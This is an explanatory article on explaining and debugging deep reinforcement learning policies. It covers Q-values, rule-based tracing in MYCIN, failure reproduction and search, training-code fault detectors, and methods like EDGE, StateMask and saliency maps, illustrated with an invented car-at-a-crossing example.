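# Explaining and debugging deep reinforcement learning policies

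## Deep reinforcement learning policies and why their errors are hard to trace

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in a sequence of situations. At every step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and passes the result on. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists Go, StarCraft II, robotics, communication networks and finance among the areas where the approach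 has succeeded.

A developer who wants to know why a deep reinforcement learning policy made an error can inspect every weight, but no weight is a rule that the developer can read. The usual way of debugging a program, finding the faulty line and changing it, therefore doesn't work.

### States, actions and returns

The standard description of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a car, the state might include its speed and the positions of nearby objects, and the actions might be to brake or to continue. An episode is one run from start to end, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards.

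Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment t onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1, while with γ = 1 (no discounting) it counts for the full 10.

Chance enters both through the world and through policies that pick actions at random, so the useful quantity is the expected return. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy π afterwards:

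$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Averaging the Q-values over the actions the policy might take in a state gives the value of that state, V. The advantage of an action is its distance from this average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. A car one street from its destination may have high Q-values for every available action, even bad ones. The advantage isolates the quality of the action by subtracting the value of the situation from the Q-value.

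Q-values also obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

The second term depends on how the policy behaves later. If a policy tends to drive badly after braking, braking gets a low Q-value for that reason alone, even if it would be sensible for a better driver.

### How a network picks an action

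Cheng and colleagues single out two prominent ways of training a network to act. In the first, the deep Q-network (DQN), the network takes in a state and puts out one estimated Q-value per action. The agent then takes the action with the largest number, which makes its policy a greedy one. During training the program stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory called the replay buffer and draws samples from it. As Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the weights θ change so as to shrink the squared gap between the network's estimate and a target:

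$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here θ⁻ are the weights of the target network, a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, which keeps training stable. Only the reward r in the target comes directly from the environment. The rest is based on the network's earlier estimate of the next state's value, so an error about one state can spread to the Q-values of the states that lead to it.

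Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy directly. The network puts out a probability for each action, and the agent usually draws its action from those probabilities. The basic method behind PPO moves the weights φ in the direction

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. PPO adds a limit, the clipped objective, on how far one update may push the policy away from its previous version; without it, training of this kind tends to be unstable. A second network, the critic, often estimates V during training.

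A DQN scores every available action, so someone investigating a failure can compare the action it took with the alternatives. A policy trained with PPO gives each action a probability, which shows how strongly the network favoured that action but not what return to expect from it. Because the agent samples its actions from these probabilities, it may also respond to the same state with a bad action on one run and a good one on the next.

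### The crossing case

In an invented example, a car controlled by a value network approaches a pedestrian crossing while someone steps off the kerb. The car can continue or brake, and returns are undiscounted. The network outputs Q(continue) = 6.4 and Q(brake) = 6.0. The margin, Q(brake) minus Q(continue), is −0.4. The policy is greedy, so the car continues.

A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, so V here equals 6.4, and the advantages are 0 for continuing and −0.4 for braking. Any change that raises the margin by more than 0.4 makes the car brake. An investigator can cover part of the input, alter an internal value, or retrain without some of the data, and measure how far the margin moves.

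The two numbers show where the error is but not what caused it. Both are predictions and may be wrong, either because the network didn't detect the pedestrian or because it did but still underestimated the chance of a collision. They may also be right, if the reward function rewards progress so much and giving way so little that driving on does earn more. A margin of −0.4 could arise in either case, so it doesn't show whether the network or the reward function needs fixing.

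### One action, one episode, a whole policy

Explainable reinforcement learning methods can be designed to explain a single action in a given situation, a particular sequence of interactions, or the policy as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts their methods into these three groups.

At the level of the action, an investigator of the crossing case asks why the margin was −0.4 in this one state. A heat map could answer this by showing which parts of the camera image moved the margin. At the level of the episode, the question is why this journey ended badly, and the answer is a moment or a chain of moments, which may or may not include the one at the kerb. At the level of the policy, the question is when this car brakes for pedestrians. The answer could be a readable model, such as a decision tree fitted to the network,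 or a short selection of informative episodes.

An answer at one level does not carry over to another. A decision tree that agrees with the network in 99 states out of 100 may be an excellent description of the policy, but the crossing may be among the states where they disagree. Likewise, a perfect explanation of why the network chose its action at this kerb does not establish whether the car would brake at the crossing one street further on.

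### How a rule-based system shows its errors

Older artificial intelligence programs had rules that people could point to. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules and could display them on request. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN prints Rule 037: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), and if the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN displays the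 rule one level up, Rule 003, which uses that category to determine the organism's identity.

HOW works in the opposite direction, tracing a conclusion back to its grounds. For the claim that the organism was facultative, the program printed Rule 027 and its certainty. For the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered. The program could do this because it built a record called the history tree as it ran. Each node held a goal and the rules the program tried for it, with a note of why any rule had failed.

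Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, turned that record into a debugging tool named TEIRESIAS. In the worked example, MYCIN has wrongly listed the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a likely cause and missed two others. TEIRESIAS shows the expert Rule 184, which fired. The expert judges the rule correct but finds that its first clause, which requires the organism's category to be unknown, should have been false in this case. TEIRESIAS then lists Rules 116 and 050, which might have settled the category, and marks the clauses at which they failed. The expert finds no fault with these rules either, so a rule must be missing, and the expert adds Rule 383. When the program reruns the case, all three errors are gone.

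Davis had planted this bug by deleting a rule, so the example shows what the tool could do with a known kind of fault but is little evidence of how often real faults were this simple. The repair did not change the rule that fired. When a rule was itself at fault, the expert could change it, since TEIRESIAS let experts alter, delete or add rules, as Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe point out in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*.

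### Where rule tracing also fails

A trace through a rule base can identify the rule behind a conclusion but not why that rule is right, and MYCIN had no record of those reasons. One of its rules withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from patients under eight. Clancey observes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule base doesn't include the reasons, which are that the drug settles in growing bone and blackens permanent teeth. There was even less reason for the order of the program's questions, which often depended on the order in which people had entered the rules.

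Larger rule-based systems were hard to follow for a different reason, because their rules interact through a shared store of facts rather than by calling one another. Each rule reads from the store and writes to it, and any other rule may react to what it writes. *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* works through an example in which five rules add two single-digit numbers. By the time they have added 4 and 2, they have written seven more rules. Even for very simple tasks, the overall behaviour of such a system "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules".

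Teams that maintained large rule bases ran into this problem. XCON, which configured computer systems for the manufacturer DEC, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it was becoming harder to change. The original developer of the rules for the Hubble Space Telescope's ground-support software handed them to a colleague with little experience of the project. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) explains that someone adding a rule for merging two exposures can easily copy the neighbouring rules, but cannot easily tell what else the new rule will disrupt. If it removes a fact that other rules depend on, those rules may never fire.

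Suwa and colleagues write that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee a fully debugged rule base. Their checker for ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment adviser, compared rules directly. In one table of eight possible situations for a single drug, it found a pair of conflicting rules, a redundant pair, and two situations that no rule covered.

A rule base can therefore surprise its owners much as a network can, but the owners can investigate more easily because a person wrote each rule and another person can read, approve or reject it. The interactions between rules are numerous but can be calculated. Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed drawing an arc wherever one rule's output could match another rule's condition, then dividing the number of arcs by the square of the number of rules. A ratio of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other. In a standard fully connected network layer,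 every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, so the same method can't exclude any interactions between units in the two layers.

### Why the same trace fails for a network

An engineer could print every multiplication behind the 6.4 and the 6.0 in the crossing case. But each Q-value is a sum of many small products, and removing any one of them usually wouldn't stop the car from driving on. Qing and colleagues call it intractable to explain a network parameter by parameter. A network is also hard to edit, because each weight affects a great many decisions, whereas Rule 184 applies only to organisms of a certain description. An engineer who raises a weight until the car brakes at this crossing also shifts its Q-values on motorways and in car parks.

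Inspecting individual units instead of weights seldom reveals one that stands for "pedestrian", because networks tend to spread each feature over many units and use each unit for many features. Suppose a layer has only two units, and a pedestrian adds (1, 0) to their outputs, a parked van adds (−0.5, 0.87) and a wet road adds (−0.5, −0.87). A reading of −0.5 on the first unit could then mean a van or a wet road, and the second unit is needed to tell which. When all three features occur together, their contributions cancel to (0, 0), the same reading as for an empty, dry street. The arrangement works well as long as the three rarely occur together. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would find neither a pedestrian unit nor this flaw.

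Errors are also hard to trace because their effects can appear many steps later. Suppose a delivery robot passes its charging point without stopping at step 40, then stops on a staircase with a flat battery at step 400. Nothing it did at step 400 was wrong. MYCIN's history tree linked each conclusion to the rules that had produced it, but a trajectory only lists the states, actions and rewards in order, without showing which of the 400 actions caused the robot to stop.

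Davis could easily rerun the Pseudomonas case because MYCIN had saved the physician's answers, and adding a rule did not change the patient. An agent's actions, however, affect what it observes next. If the car at the crossing brakes, the next camera frames show a person walking past the bonnet; if it continues, they show the road beyond. The log of the failed journey contains only the frames recorded after the car continued. To find out what braking would have led to, an investigator needs a simulator or another way to produce the missing frames.

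The same dependence exists in training. TEIRESIAS stored Rule 383 with its author's name, the date (18 December 1975) and a sentence on why the expert had added it. A network's weights have no such record. Each weight results from a very large number of small updates, and in the usual setting the data behind those updates came from earlier versions of the policy itself. If an early version of the car's policy happened to favour a bypass, it would have met and recorded few crossings, leaving later versions with little data from which to learn about pedestrians. The cause of the failure would then be a tendency that the finished policy no longer has, which also complicates any method that assigns blame to individual training records. Some agents learn instead from a fixed set of recorded experience, but its contents still depend on the behaviour of the other policies that produced it.

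Even complete knowledge of a policy's behaviour would not determine its goal, since different reward functions can produce the same actions. In the simplest example, doubling every reward changes the values in the crossing case to 12.8 and 12.0 but leaves the choice the same. A more important example is a car that always stops behind other cars at red lights. It may have learned to obey the signal, or only to avoid hitting the car in front, and these goals would lead to different actions when it reaches a red light first. The purpose of Clancey's tetracycline rule was also unclear from what the rule did, but one could ask a physician.

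### Which method answers which question

Researchers have no agreed way to classify the methods that try to fill these gaps. Saulières sorts them by what they explain. Qing and colleagues sort them by which part of the learning problem a method clarifies: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Cheng and colleagues sort them by whether the explanation lies in input features, time steps, training data or the model itself. Someone investigating a failure will find it more useful to choose a method by the question they need to answer.

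| Question | Kind of method | What an answer would look like in the crossing case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure happen again, and which decision mattered? | Replay under controlled conditions; search for the critical step, where a different action would have changed the outcome | Braking at this step, or easing off some steps earlier, prevents the failure |
| Which inputs did the action depend on? | Attribution to inputs; counterfactual inputs, which change one thing in the scene | With one object removed from the image, the margin rises above zero |
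| Which reward or goal did the action serve? | Splitting the Q-value into parts, one for each kind of reward; inferring a reward from behaviour | The 0.4 in favour of continuing comes from the reward for progress |
| What did the network compute on the way? | Probes, small classifiers that read a concept from internal activations; interventions on those activations | The pedestrian is present in the activations but has little effect on Q(brake) |
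| Which training experience led to this? | Attribution to training data; retraining without selected records | Removing a group of early episodes changes the margin |
| What rule does the policy follow in general? | A surrogate policy, meaning a readable model that imitates the network; summaries of typical episodes | "Brake if a pedestrian is nearer than a certain distance", with a list of exceptions |
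| What reasons does the policy itself write down? | Reading and testing written reasoning, for agents that produce text before they act | A sentence about the pedestrian, which may or may not have influenced the action |
| Is the explanation true of the policy, and does the repair hold? | Fidelity tests, which change what the explanation marks as important and measure the effect; reruns after the repair | The margin moves as the explanation predicts, and the repaired car brakes here without new faults elsewhere |

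## Reproducing a failure and finding the decision that caused it

To explain a failure, investigators first have to reproduce it, because they test each explanation by changing something, such as an input or an action, and comparing the result with the original failure. They then look for the step at which a different action would have changed the outcome. This step often comes well before the damage occurs.

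### What the log must contain

In the crossing case, the car drove on at step 40 and hit the pedestrian some steps later. Pedestrians and traffic behave differently from run to run, so only about 5 in 100 reruns from step 40 end in a collision. An engineer who reran the scene ten times would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing a collision, and would need 59 reruns for a 95 per cent chance. With a complete simulator log, the engineer can reproduce the original collision in one rerun.

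| What to log | What it makes possible | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, exactly as the network received them | Showing the network the same scene again | Investigators can't tell a bad image from a bad decision |
| Recurrent state, the memory that some networks carry from step to step | Restarting in the middle of an episode | The network restarts with an empty memory and may act differently |
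| Action probabilities and the action taken | Telling a firm preference from an unlucky draw | A one-in-a-hundred action looks like the policy's usual choice |
| Value estimates | Comparing the predicted return with the actual one | Nothing indicates when the prediction went wrong |
| Random seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generators of the policy and the simulator | Repeating the episode exactly | Investigators can only estimate how often the failure occurs |
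| Checkpoint, the saved weights | Examining the policy that failed | Investigators may examine a later version that lacks the fault |
| Environment version, with the simulator's full state | Restoring the same world | If the failure disappears, a change in the simulator may be the reason |

Engineers can recompute the probabilities and value estimates from the observations, the recurrent state and the checkpoint. Logging them is still useful because a mismatch between the logged and recomputed numbers means one of the other records is wrong.

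Retraining cannot reliably replace a lost checkpoint, because a different seed may produce a network without the fault. Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, surveyed 19 developers and researchers, one of whom complained that "performance may greatly vary from one seed to another".

An accident on a real road can't be replayed from a random seed. Engineers have to rebuild the scene in a simulator from whatever the car recorded, and a legally required recorder may store much less than the table lists. The rebuilt scene is then an approximation, and the policy may still have been at fault even if the failure doesn't recur in it.

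A perfect replay of one failure can also lead investigators to explain the wrong thing. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) warn that an explanation of a single episode may overfit its circumstances. In their example, a music service plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to 10 per cent of all requests. The frequency needs explaining, not any single choice of the song. They therefore define a behaviour as a function that takes a whole policy and returns a number, usually an average of the policy's outputs over a fixed set of observations. For the car, that number could be the share of 500 stored kerbside scenes in which it brakes. Computing this share doesn't require a simulator, and a low share would mean that the failure at this crossing is part of a pattern.

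### Searching for failures before deployment

Developers can also look for failures before anyone gets hurt. Random driving in a simulator finds them slowly if the policy is good, so several methods direct the search. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to control disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and rewards it for causing a failure through disturbances likely to occur in reality. MDPFuzz makes small changes to starting situations and keeps those that lower the return or lead to sequences of states unlike any found so far. STARLA, a search-based testing method, uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and alter recorded episodes over many generations, and a trained model to predict which episodes are likely to contain a fault.

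*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler search. Training produces a record of starting situations and how each one ended. For a cart balancing a pole, a starting situation is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. A neural network learns from this record to predict which starts will end in failure. The program then generates 500 random starts, keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until it has 100 starts.

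To measure how much this search adds, Thomas and colleagues used mutation testing, in which developers damage a program on purpose and check whether their tests detect the damage. They trained ten normal agents and ten damaged ones for each kind of damage, pairing each damaged agent with a normal one that used the same random seeds. A test set exposed a damaged agent if that agent failed significantly more often than its partner (p below 0.05 on Fisher's exact test, which compares two success-and-failure counts). For comparison, they drew 200 random starts and kept the 50 that the normal agent handled most comfortably.

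| Task (training method) | Damaged agents exposed by easy starts | Damaged agents exposed by searched starts |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (DQN) | 66% | 71% |
| Landing a spacecraft (PPO) | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car (SAC, a method for continuous actions such as steering) | 20% | 95% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot (SAC) | 0% | 17% |

These percentages are averages over the kinds of damage. In the parking task, one kind was cutting training short. The easy starts exposed none of the agents damaged in this way, while the searched starts exposed 80 per cent, so a policy with a serious training fault can pass a set of easy tests. Searches can also miss faults. In the humanoid task, even the harder starts left most of the damage undetected.

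The search looks for situations that cause failures, so the failure rate among its results is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. If the search tries 100 starting states and 20 lead to collisions, the developer has 20 cases to investigate but still has to measure separately how often such states occur.

### Ruling out a fault in the training program

A policy may act badly because the program that trained it contains a bug. Such programs often run to the end without an error message but produce a worse policy. Investigators should check for bugs first, since otherwise they may spend weeks trying to explain behavior caused only by a wrong line of training code.

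Nikanjam and colleagues collected 329 questions from Stack Overflow and 432 issue reports from GitHub. After they removed ordinary programming errors and problems with the frameworks, 27 faults of 11 types remained. One developer's cart-and-pole agent had stopped improving at a low reward because it always took the action with the highest Q-value and never explored by trying random actions. Of the developers and researchers surveyed, 89 per cent had encountered this fault, and 63 per cent called it both serious and hard to fix.

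Thomas and colleagues reviewed 2,787 posts and GitHub records, focusing on people who use ready-made training software, and identified 48 types of fault. Some involve the reward, such as a reward function that doesn't cover everything the agent might do. Others involve the state, such as one that leaves out information the agent needs. The raters' agreement on what went wrong in a post was 0.546 before discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.667. It rose to 0.926 after discussion.

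A missing end-of-episode flag, another fault in both catalogues, is a coding error that can look like bad judgement. A collision ends the episode, so a DQN's training target for it should not include the value of a next state, and the flag makes the program leave that value out. Suppose the flag is missing and the simulator has already started a new journey worth 48. The target for a collision with a reward of −100 then becomes −100 + 48 = −52, and the network learns that collisions are about half as bad as they are.

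Some faults are visible in the code. Nikanjam and colleagues built DRLinter, which converts a DQN program into a graph of its parts and checks the graph against a rule for each type of fault. On 21 faulty programs, 15 of them with planted faults, it found 75 per cent of the faults and reported no false positives.

Other faults appear only while the program runs. RLExplorer monitors training and prints a warning when it detects abnormal behaviour. It checks, among other things, whether the target network is being updated, whether exploration declines too quickly, whether the agent repeats one action more than ten times, and whether the network's outputs for a fixed batch of states change sharply between two updates. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, tested it on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, including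 the one that never explored. It correctly diagnosed 10 of the 12 faults and lengthened training by 16 per cent on average. It failed to diagnose a wrongly computed discounted reward and a missing activation function (a non-linear step between layers).

With only 12 faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that detection rate runs from about 52 to 98 per cent. Nine of the 11 programs used the same cart-and-pole task. RLExplorer also printed warnings about problems that the forum posts didn't mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues judged these related to the main fault, but they had no complete list of faults to check against, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

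In a study of RLExplorer, 15 practitioners looked for five faults planted in a short program. Working by hand for 15 minutes, they found 0.87 faults on average, and six found none. With RLExplorer, they found an average of 3.13 more in 10 minutes. This 3.6-fold difference probably overstates the tool's benefit, because everyone worked by hand first and already knew the code by the second round. But the researchers had marked where the faults were, which must have helped in the first round too.

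RLExplorer must run during training, so using it on a finished policy means training again. Its checks are also designed for agents that learn poorly overall. A car that drives well but misjudges one kind of crossing could pass every check.

### Scoring each step by its Q-values

If the program is sound, the next step is to find out which of the episode's decisions mattered. Little research addresses this. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and counted 11 papers that explain a trajectory, compared with 105 that explain single actions and 192 that explain whole policies.

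The cheapest method subtracts the worst Q-value in a state from the best:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the importance score used by HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises a policy by showing people short clips from the highest-scoring states. The method was tested on whether such clips help people judge game-playing agents, not on whether they help find the cause of a failure. Computing the score takes one subtraction per step with a DQN, but PPO requires estimating the Q-values first.

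A high score means that a lot depends on the choice, and the policy may well have chosen correctly. On a road with oncoming lorries, staying in lane is far better than swerving, so every step there gets a high score even if the car drives perfectly. To find a mistake, an investigator has to compare the best action with the action the policy took:

$$M(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{taken}})$$

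If the policy is greedy, the network's own Q-values can't identify the mistake, because M is zero at every step, including the one that caused the accident. The importance score has a similar weakness. It is only 0.4 at step 40, and a network that underestimates a danger will tend to score the dangerous moment low. Detecting the mistake requires measuring returns in some other way.

### Learning which steps matter

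EDGE works from logged episodes and needs no access to the network. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, fit a model that predicts the final reward of an episode from its states and actions. A recurrent network first condenses each step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs receive similar outputs, then assigns each step a value f. This value combines a part based on the similarity between steps with a part based on the similarity between whole episodes, and the predicted reward y of episode i is a weighted sum of its step values:

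$$f = \alpha_t f_t + \alpha_e f_e, \qquad y_i = \sum_t w_t f^{(i)}_t + \varepsilon$$

The weight w_t is the importance of step t. In this basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, which suits games that always start in a similar way. It suits driving less well, because step 40 may be a crossing on one journey and a motorway on the next. A variant computes separate weights for each episode. AIRS, which the survey by Cheng and colleagues describes as a local method, also learns from stored episodes but estimates how much each state contributed to the reward of one particular episode. According to the survey, such methods depend on the quality of the stored episodes and perform poorly on states that those episodes don't contain.

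Fitting the full Gaussian process would take time proportional to the cube of the number of recorded steps, so Guo and colleagues use a small set of representative points in place of the steps.

"EDGE: Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies" tests its method by changing the policy's actions at the steps the method marks as important. The test replays an episode up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, forces random actions during that run, and then lets the policy finish. A large change in reward from a short run suggests that the method found steps that affect the outcome. The score is log(p_l) − log(p_d), where p_l is the run's share of the episode and p_d is the change in reward as a share of the largest possible change. Lower scores are better. A run that covers 5 per cent of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum scores log(0.05) − log(0.5), or about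 −2.3 in natural logarithms. EDGE had the best scores in all three main test games.

In the video game Pong, EDGE marked the moments when a winning agent hit the ball and, in a lost game, the last few steps, when the agent missed it. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the agent being out of position. If so, the agent made its mistake earlier, when it moved to the wrong place, and the marked steps show the consequences. A model trained to predict the result of a game can score well by finding such moments.

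StateMask measures importance by experiment. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, which observes each state and decides whether to leave the policy's action alone (0) or replace it with a random different one (1). If η stands for expected total reward, π̄ for the original policy and π_θ for the policy with the mask switched on, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \left|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar{\pi})\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[a^{\text{mask}}] \geq c$$

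The mask learns to interfere without changing the result. The condition on the right forces it to interfere at least a fraction c of the time; otherwise it could satisfy the objective by doing nothing. The critical steps are those where it does not interfere. The method needs no access to the policy's value estimates, but it needs a simulator and new training for each policy it explains. *RICE*, a 2024 method, uses the resulting scores when retraining a policy.

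Across ten games, switching on the mask changed the average reward by a mean of 5 per cent and a maximum of 15 per cent. StateMask also scored higher than EDGE and two methods based on value functions in the test of forced random actions. One of those two methods cites HIGHLIGHTS but ranks states by their value, V(s), so the comparison doesn't show how well the best-minus-worst score would have done.

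The size of StateMask's lead over EDGE depends on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which a simulated runner must get past a blocker, Guo and colleagues reported that random actions at the 30 steps EDGE marked most often cut the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points. In the StateMask comparison, with interference at 10 per cent of the steps, the win rate fell by 2.6 points for EDGE and 36 for StateMask. In Connect 4, the two methods had similar results, with falls of 33 points for EDGE and 35 for StateMask.

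A survey asked 41 people which explanation best matched their intuition. StateMask's choice of critical steps was preferred by 71 per cent for a nearly optimal agent and by 59 per cent for a weaker one. However, people's intuition may be wrong about an agent that behaves strangely.

StateMask can also miss steps that matter. If random actions raise the reward by 3 at one step and lower it by 3 at another, the mask can randomize the actions at both without changing the total, so both steps look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The objective also uses an absolute difference, so the list of critical steps mixes likely mistakes, where random actions would help, with good decisions, where they would hurt.

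### Replacing the action and running the episode again

The most direct method is to change one action and observe what happens. The investigator restores the simulator to the state before step t, forces an action, lets the policy make all later decisions, and records the return and whether the failure occurred. Because chance affects every run, the investigator repeats this with many seeds and averages the results. The average return estimates the forced action's Q-value without relying on the network's estimate, so M(s) is meaningful when computed from these averages.

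Restoring the state includes restoring the policy's memory. When Guo and colleagues replace a recurrent policy's actions with random ones, they keep feeding it observations so that its memory has no gap when it resumes control.

The method requires a lot of computation. Testing two actions at each of 50 steps, with 100 rollouts (simulated runs to the end of the episode) per action, takes 10,000 rollouts. In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2021), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues conjecture that only a few decisions in a run improve on a simple default action. They rank states with statistical fault localisation, a debugging technique that compares many successful and failed runs to find which parts of a program are associated with failure. An investigator could use this kind of ranking, or StateMask's, to choose a few steps for full testing.

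Scanning many steps also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 50 comparisons could yield two or three differences by chance, so the chosen step needs a second test with new seeds.

Replacing a single action can fail to reveal a mistake that spans several steps. If the investigator forces the car to brake at one step and the policy accelerates again at the next, the collision may still happen. The investigator then has to hold the new action for several steps. The results also depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrian reacts to a braking car.

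### Which decision to explain at the crossing

In the crossing case, an engineer runs 100 rollouts for each action from step 40. Each collision costs 100.

| Action at step 40 | Collisions in 100 rollouts | Measured average return | Network's Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Brake | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Continuing would have earned 9.0 on average without collision penalties, but five collisions in 100 runs reduce that to 4.0. The network estimates the return from braking correctly but overestimates that from continuing by 2.4. The measured mistake M is 2.0, but it is zero when calculated from the network's own estimates. Braking earns more under the current reward function, so the first thing to check is the network's estimate for continuing.

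A missing end-of-episode flag would produce exactly this error, but in this example the engineer has checked the flag and found it set correctly, so the error has another cause. If the network had learned that a collision reduces the return by 52, its estimate for continuing would be 9.0 − 0.05 × 52 = 6.4.

At step 44 the car is closer to the pedestrian, and braking no longer changes the collision rate. The decision to explain is therefore the one at step 40, even though a heat map of the camera image at step 44 might look more dramatic.

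The evidence for that is still weak. With 5 collisions in 100 rollouts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true collision rate is 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. Continuing earns less than braking only if the rate is above 3 per cent, because 9.0 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.0, and the interval includes rates below that. Even zero collisions in 100 rollouts after braking is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. Fisher's test on 5 against 0 gives p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the engineer ran 1,000 rollouts per action and the observed rates stayed the same, the interval for continuing would narrow to between 3.7 and 6.5 per cent. The average return for continuing would then be between about 2.5 and 5.3, clearly below the 6.0 for braking.

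## Finding which inputs the action depended on

At step 40, the camera image shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and another car driving ahead in the same lane. The network's Q-value for continuing is 0.4 higher than for braking, and the engineer wants to know how much each object contributed to that difference. The engineer can paint over one or both objects with plausible road and pavement and measure the margin, Q(brake) minus Q(continue), each time.

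| Visible in the image | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither object | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian only | 1.0 |
| Lead vehicle only | −1.0 |
| Both (the original image) | −0.4 |

Roughly speaking, all methods that attribute an action to inputs change the input and measure how the output changes. A network needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pedestrian from an image means replacing the pedestrian's pixels with something else, and the result depends on the replacement.

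### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

The cheapest method takes the gradient of an output f, such as the margin, with respect to every pixel:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network computes all these numbers. A heat map of them drawn over the image is called a saliency map, the general term for a picture of how strongly each region affects the output.

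A gradient map measures the effect of slightly changing a pixel's brightness, not of removing the pixel, and this effect can be zero even for a pixel that matters. Suppose part of the network responds to a pedestrian's bright jacket, and its response rises with brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is zero, although a dark jacket would have produced no response. Gradient maps are also hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) explains that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image unlike any real one.

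Integrated gradients deal with the flat response by starting from a baseline image x′, often a black one, and adding up the gradients on the way from there to the real image:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The path from black to the jacket's brightness of 0.9 includes the range where the response rises, so the jacket gets credit for that rise. The attributions of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). Removing an input here means fading it to the baseline, so a pixel that already has the baseline's colour gets an attribution of exactly zero. With a black baseline, a pedestrian dressed in black at night would get almost no credit, however strongly the network reacted to the shape. A white baseline would give a different attribution map for the same decision.

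### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. Their method blurs a small patch around pixel (i, j) of the current frame I_t:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

A(I_t) is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score of the patch is half the squared change in the network's raw action scores π_u, before it converts them to probabilities:

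$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

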